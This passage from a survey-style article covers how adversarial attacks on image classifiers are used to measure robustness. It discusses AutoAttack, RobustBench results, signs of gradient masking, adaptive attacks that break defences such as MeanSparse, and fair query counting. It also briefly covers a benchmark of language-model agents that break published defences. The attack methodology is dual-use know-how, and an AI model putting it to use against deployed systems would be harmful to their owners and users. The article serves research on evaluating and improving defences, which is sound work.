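An attacker with access to the trees themselves does better with a search designed for trees. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) describes a search that moves from one combination of leaves to a neighbouring one that differs in a single tree, each time looking for a misclassified combination closer to the original input. The paper reports that, on large ensembles, this search is up to thousands of times faster than the exact mixed-integer method and finds smaller perturbations than hard-label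 attacks do.

The remaining case for CMA-ES is a tree ensemble that the attacker can only query. A proper test would fix an L-infinity budget, run CMA-ES, Square Attack and a plain evolution strategy with the same number of queries, and use an exact solver to count the adversarial examples each one missed. None of the CMA-ES experiments described here did this.

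## Using the attacks to measure robustness (2020–2026)

An attack that fails on an image may have missed an adversarial example, so counting its failures gives only an upper limit on a classifier's robustness.

### Upper and lower bounds

A classifier's true robust accuracy is the share of test images it labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. As *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) points out, computing it is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, so researchers settle for bounds on it.

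Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack fools it on 400 of those. Each success proves that the classifier is not robust on that image, so its true robust accuracy is at most 50%. The classifier may or may not be robust on the other 500 images, so a better attack can only lower this upper bound.

A verifier gives a lower limit on robust accuracy. It calculates a range that must contain the network's outputs for every image in the allowed set. If the correct class has the highest score even in the worst case, no attack within that set can succeed on the original image. If a verifier proves 350 of the images safe, the true robust accuracy is between 35% and 50%.

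These ranges are often too wide. Suppose a pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6, two hidden units h₁ and h₂ both copy it, and the correct class leads by 0.1 + h₁ − h₂. The lead is always 0.1 because the units are equal. A verifier that tracks each unit separately has to allow for h₁ = 0.4 and h₂ = 0.6, which would make the lead −0.1, so it can't certify the image even though no attack within the pixel's range could change the classification. Croce and colleagues say that certified methods often underestimate robustness significantly, especially when training didn't involve certification.

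When a network is trained for verification, the proven lower bound on its robust accuracy and the upper bound found by attack can nearly meet. Croce and Hein attacked one such MNIST network with an L-infinity budget of 0.3. The proven lower bound was 93.32%, and their attack gave an upper bound of 93.96%, which left only 64 of the 10,000 test digits undecided. The network's designers had reported 96.38%, so their own attack had missed at least 242 vulnerable digits.

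### AutoAttack

Many published figures were too high because someone had chosen a poor step size or loss. Croce and Hein's answer was AutoAttack, an ensemble that leaves the user nothing to tune. It runs four attacks in order:

1. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, with 100 iterations and no restarts.
2. Auto-PGD on the targeted DLR loss, with 100 iterations for each of the nine most likely wrong classes.
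3. FAB, also with 100 iterations for each of nine targets. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and at each step it treats the boundary between the correct class and the target as flat.
4. Square Attack, the random search over blocks of pixels, with 5,000 queries.

Each attack runs only on the images that earlier attacks failed on, and a single success counts an image as non-robust. The first three attacks use gradients, so one fault in the gradients can weaken all of them. Square Attack only compares scores, so it can still make progress where the gradient is zero or misleading.

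One attack isn't enough to measure robustness, as the accuracies below show for CIFAR-10 networks at L-infinity budgets of about 8/255. The last column is the robust accuracy each network's designers had claimed.

| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, 2017 | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
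| Pang and colleagues, not adversarially trained | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| *Bilateral Adversarial Training* | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% | 66.9% |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

Every attack except the DLR version fails badly on at least one of these networks. Across all the deterministic models tested, the DLR attack was never more than 12 points behind the best single attack, while the cross-entropy attack was up to 89 points behind. In the fourth row, the ensemble also beats its best member by about two points, because different attacks succeed on different images. Athalye and colleagues had recommended scoring this way in 2018, using the best attack for each image instead of the attack with the best average.

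AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for all but one of 49 deterministic models. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them and more than 30 for eight. For the one exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher. That model's designers had tested it using PGD with 200 iterations and 180 restarts, or 36,000 gradient steps per image, while AutoAttack's three gradient attacks use a total of 1,900 iterations.

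Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on randomised defences, averaging 20 gradients for each Auto-PGD step. Every score fell, one from 47.6% to 9.9%. They recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence but don't claim it is the strongest possible attack.

### RobustBench's rules and scores

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on submitted models at the usual L-infinity and L2 budgets. A submitted classifier must generally have non-zero input gradients, always give the same output for the same image, and classify without running an optimisation loop.

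Those rules exclude the designs most likely to make AutoAttack overestimate robustness. They also exclude decision trees and defences that round their inputs, so RobustBench has no scores for the classifiers that most need a gradient-free attack. Croce and colleagues argue that gradient-free attacks perform worse than gradient-based ones and that BPDA is hard to standardise. They also knew of no defence that achieved competitive robustness solely by having zero gradients. The exclusion is reasonable for a leaderboard, but it means that only one-off experiments measure the robustness of tree ensembles.

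On April 2, 2026, RobustBench listed these results for CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. "Best known" is the lowest accuracy measured under AutoAttack or any additional attack.

| Rank | Network | Clean | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16, 300 million extra synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| 2 | The same network with MeanSparse added | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
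| 11 | Leader in March 2021 | 92.23% | 66.58% | 66.56% |
| 79 | PGD training, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| 99 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

No entry on this list dates from after 2024. Progress may have stalled, or people may have stopped submitting models, and the leaderboard doesn't show which.

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counts 30 RobustBench models for ImageNet at a budget of 4/255, with an average robust accuracy of 46.69%. The one ImageNet network that Croce and Hein tested at that budget in 2020 had 27.6%. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports a self-measured 71.0% under AutoAttack, presumably at the same budget, for a model with a billion parameters trained on a billion images.

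Bunzel mainly studies how much clean accuracy robust models lose. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, they lose an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. More than half of the CIFAR-10 comparisons use a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one.

Small differences between robust scores should be interpreted carefully because many papers shorten the test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, cuts the iterations from 100 to 40 and uses a quarter of the test images. Its scores are about 0.5 points higher than RobustBench's, more than the 0.38-point gap between fourth and fifth place on the CIFAR-10 list. Leaving out FAB is probably harmless for models trained with ordinary adversarial training, where it rarely finds adversarial examples that the other attacks miss, but it was the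 best single attack on *Bilateral Adversarial Training*.

### Signs that an attack has failed

A researcher who has no verifier can still check whether an attack is working, using facts that hold for any classifier.

If PGD saves the best point it finds, running it for longer should not weaken it, so accuracy after 100 steps should be no higher than after 20 from the same starting points. If it is higher, the code may be returning the last point instead of the best one. Auto-PGD is a partial exception because a longer run also changes when it reduces its step size, so accuracy can be slightly higher after more steps by chance. Accuracy that levels off as steps increase does not by itself show that the classifier is robust.

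An attack with an unlimited budget should reduce accuracy to zero. With an L-infinity budget of 1 on pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn any image into any other, so the true robust accuracy is zero unless the classifier gives every possible image the same label. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image uniform grey, so the true robust accuracy for ten equally common classes is at most 10%. If PGD leaves 30% accuracy at a budget of 1, it has failed on 30% of the images even though a successful perturbation existed for each of them.

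When a gradient-free attack beats PGD, that suggests gradient masking. A clear example is the k-winners-take-all network in the AutoAttack table, which keeps only the k largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Its output therefore jumps whenever a small change to the image alters which activations are kept. FAB, which uses gradients, left the network's accuracy at 79.28%, the same as on clean images, while the gradient-free Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. RobustBench now lists 7.40%, after one run of Auto-PGD on cross-entropy and 30 restarts of Square Attack.

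This last check can flag a network that is in fact robust. On the verified MNIST network, Square Attack lowered accuracy to 93.97%, while the best gradient attack lowered it only to 94.88%. The gradients were slightly misleading, but at least 93.32% of the digits are provably safe.

The check can also miss a serious overestimate. In Croce and Hein's tests, one network had 56.64% accuracy under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss and 61.30% under Square Attack. A researcher who ran only those two attacks would have seen nothing wrong, but AutoAttack reduced the accuracy to 34.22%. Another network had 59.09% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 64.22% under Square Attack and 29.35% under AutoAttack. Switching Auto-PGD to the DLR loss revealed both overestimates.

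An attack that uses normalised units by mistake can pass all three checks, because it is a working attack with a smaller budget than the researcher intended.

### Attacks built for one defence

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, using everything known about the defence and limited only by the threat model. AutoAttack, by contrast, applies the same procedure to every classifier.

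By 2020 most defence papers included some adaptive evaluation, but it was often weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences from leading conferences, even though the designers had run adaptive tests on all of them. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and the team concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need tuning to the particular defence.

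MeanSparse, published in June 2024, shows how this happens even on a leaderboard with strict rules. It takes an adversarially trained network and inserts an operation between layers that replaces any internal value close to its average with the average. If the average is 1.0 and the threshold is 0.2, then 1.1 becomes 1.0, while 1.3 stays as it is. This is meant to remove the small internal variations that an attacker exploits.

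Adding MeanSparse to the leading CIFAR-10 network raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, an apparent record. But the operation is flat inside its threshold, so its derivative there is zero and part of the gradient disappears. Auto-PGD with BPDA, which gets around such flat steps, reduced accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's score.

The same thing happened on a second network, where MeanSparse appeared to raise accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08% until the adapted attack brought it down to 68.94%. All these figures are upper bounds, so they don't prove that MeanSparse does harm, but they leave no evidence of a benefit. Bunzel's July 2026 paper still calls the first MeanSparse network the most robust on CIFAR-10 and quotes 75.28%.

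An older defence, from 2021, fell further. It added a "neural ODE" block, a layer defined by a differential equation, to an adversarially trained network. The defence's accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack, but 64.20% on adversarial examples made with Auto-PGD on the original network and then transferred. The original network had 66.56% accuracy under AutoAttack.

For plain adversarial training, stronger attacks have changed much less. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list, a newer attack called MALT lowered the leading model's robust accuracy from 42.67% to 42.66%. An adapted attack lowered that of a MeanSparse network on the same list from 44.78% to 42.25%. Where the AutoAttack and best-known columns agree, though, it may be because nobody has tried another attack.

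### Counting gradient steps and queries

Comparing PGD with an evolution strategy is harder than comparing two gradient attacks, because PGD computes gradients while an evolution strategy only queries the model. Several other conditions are easy to equalise. Both attacks should start from the same correctly classified images, use the same norm and ε in pixel units, and count as successful if any point they evaluate is misclassified. The comparison is unfair if the evolution strategy stops at its first success while PGD is judged only on its final point.

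The cost needs more thought. One PGD step takes a forward pass and a backward pass. A backward pass to the pixels costs about as much as a forward pass, or about twice as much if the software also computes gradients for the weights. A query takes one forward pass. For one image, ignoring the final check after each restart:

| | 20-step PGD, 5 restarts | 10,000-query search |
|---|---|---|
| Forward passes | 5 × 20 = 100 | 10,000 |
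| Backward passes | 5 × 20 = 100 | 0 |
| Total in forward passes | 200 to 300 | 10,000 |

The search therefore uses 33 to 50 times as much computation. With the same computation, PGD could run 166 to 250 restarts instead of five. Meunier and colleagues' comparison on an adversarially trained network was even more uneven, because it compared 20 steps of PGD with searches of up to 20,000 queries.

Running time can differ from both counts. The five restarts can run in parallel, so PGD needs only 20 steps in sequence. On a CIFAR-10 image, a CMA-ES attack with the default 28 candidates per generation needs 358 successive generations to use 10,000 queries, though a graphics processor can evaluate all 28 candidates in a generation together.

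If the attacker can't run a backward pass, an attack should be measured in queries rather than computation. Estimating one CIFAR-10 gradient by finite differences takes 6,144 queries, so 10,000 queries are enough for fewer than two gradients, while PGD with five restarts uses 100 gradients.

The right comparison depends on why someone is measuring robustness. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives several reasons, including defence against real attackers and tracking how far machine decisions still differ from human ones. In defence, the number of queries matters if the attacker has only query access. The attacker's access is irrelevant when comparing machine decisions with human ones, so a researcher should use every available attack and keep the best result for each image.

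### When failures drop out of the average

Leaving failed attacks out of the average query count, as Meunier and colleagues apparently did, can reverse a ranking. Qiu and colleagues are unusual in printing two averages, one over all images and, in brackets, one over successful attacks only. These are their untargeted results for Inception v3, with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries:

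| Attack | Success | Mean, all images | Mean, successes only | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1+1)-ES | 69.52% | 3,126.9 | 114.0 | 32 |
| NES | 86.94% | 1,765.5 | 528.4 | 71 |
| CMA-ES | 98.91% | 451.2 | 346.1 | 53 |

On successes alone, the (1+1)-ES appears three times as efficient as CMA-ES. Over all images, it needs almost seven times as many queries. The two averages differ because the first includes every failure at the full limit:

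$$0.6952\times114.0+0.3048\times10{,}000\approx3{,}127$$

CMA-ES succeeds on most of the hard images that the (1+1)-ES fails on, but the queries it uses on them raise its average per successful attack. In the targeted attacks on ResNet-50, successful attacks took an average of 2,960 queries with NES and 4,142 with CMA-ES, although NES succeeded on 4% of images and CMA-ES on 77%. Including the queries used in failed attacks, NES needed about 229,000 queries per success and CMA-ES about 7,100.

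Counting each failed attack as having used the full query limit is better, but the average then depends on the limit. If the (1+1)-ES stayed stuck on the same images, raising the limit to 100,000 queries would raise its average to about 30,600, even though the attack hadn't changed. The median doesn't depend on the limit when more than half the attacks succeed, but it doesn't reflect how many queries the hard images take, and here it again makes the (1+1)-ES look better. The share of images successfully attacked within 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries would show both its fast start and its later failures.

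### Benchmarks for attacks and attackers

Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) evaluate the attacks themselves in *Evaluating the Evaluators*. They blame unreliable comparisons between attacks on mismatched models, unverified implementations and unequal computing budgets. Their benchmark, AttackBench, runs existing implementations of gradient-based attacks under the same conditions and ranks them by a measure called optimality.

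Ranking implementations is useful because two libraries' versions of the same attack can have different defaults or bugs. But nobody knows the smallest adversarial perturbation for most images on a large network, so any practical measure of optimality has to use the smallest one found so far as its reference. An attack can match that reference even when a smaller perturbation exists. AttackBench also covers only gradient-based attacks, so it doesn't show how CMA-ES compares with PGD.

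Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested Tramèr and colleagues' claim about automation with *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark that measures whether a language model agent can break published defences without human help. It includes both real research code and simpler versions written like homework exercises.

| Attacker | Exercise-style defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Their strongest agent on the exercises | 75% | 13% |
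| A stronger language model | 54% | 21% |

The order reverses between the columns, so skill on tidy exercises was a poor guide to skill on real code. The results date from March 2025, and language models have improved so much since then that 21% is no longer a safe estimate of their ability. Even 21% is evidence against the strict claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated, though most of the real defences survived.

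Rando and colleagues are more pessimistic in *Position* (2025). They argue that progress has been slow even on "toy" problems such as small image perturbations, and that weak evaluations have often held it back. Research has since moved to language models, whose problems they consider less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. The version published in 2026 has a blunter title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

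A program can check whether an attack on an image classifier succeeded by comparing the perturbation with ε and the predicted label with the correct one. A general-purpose language model has no single task to protect, so people first have to agree on which outputs count as failures.

Progress on CIFAR-10 has also been slow. RobustBench's best AutoAttack score without a later correction is about 30 points above the 2017 network's, but under attack that leading model still misclassifies about a fifth of the 32×32 images it would otherwise classify correctly.
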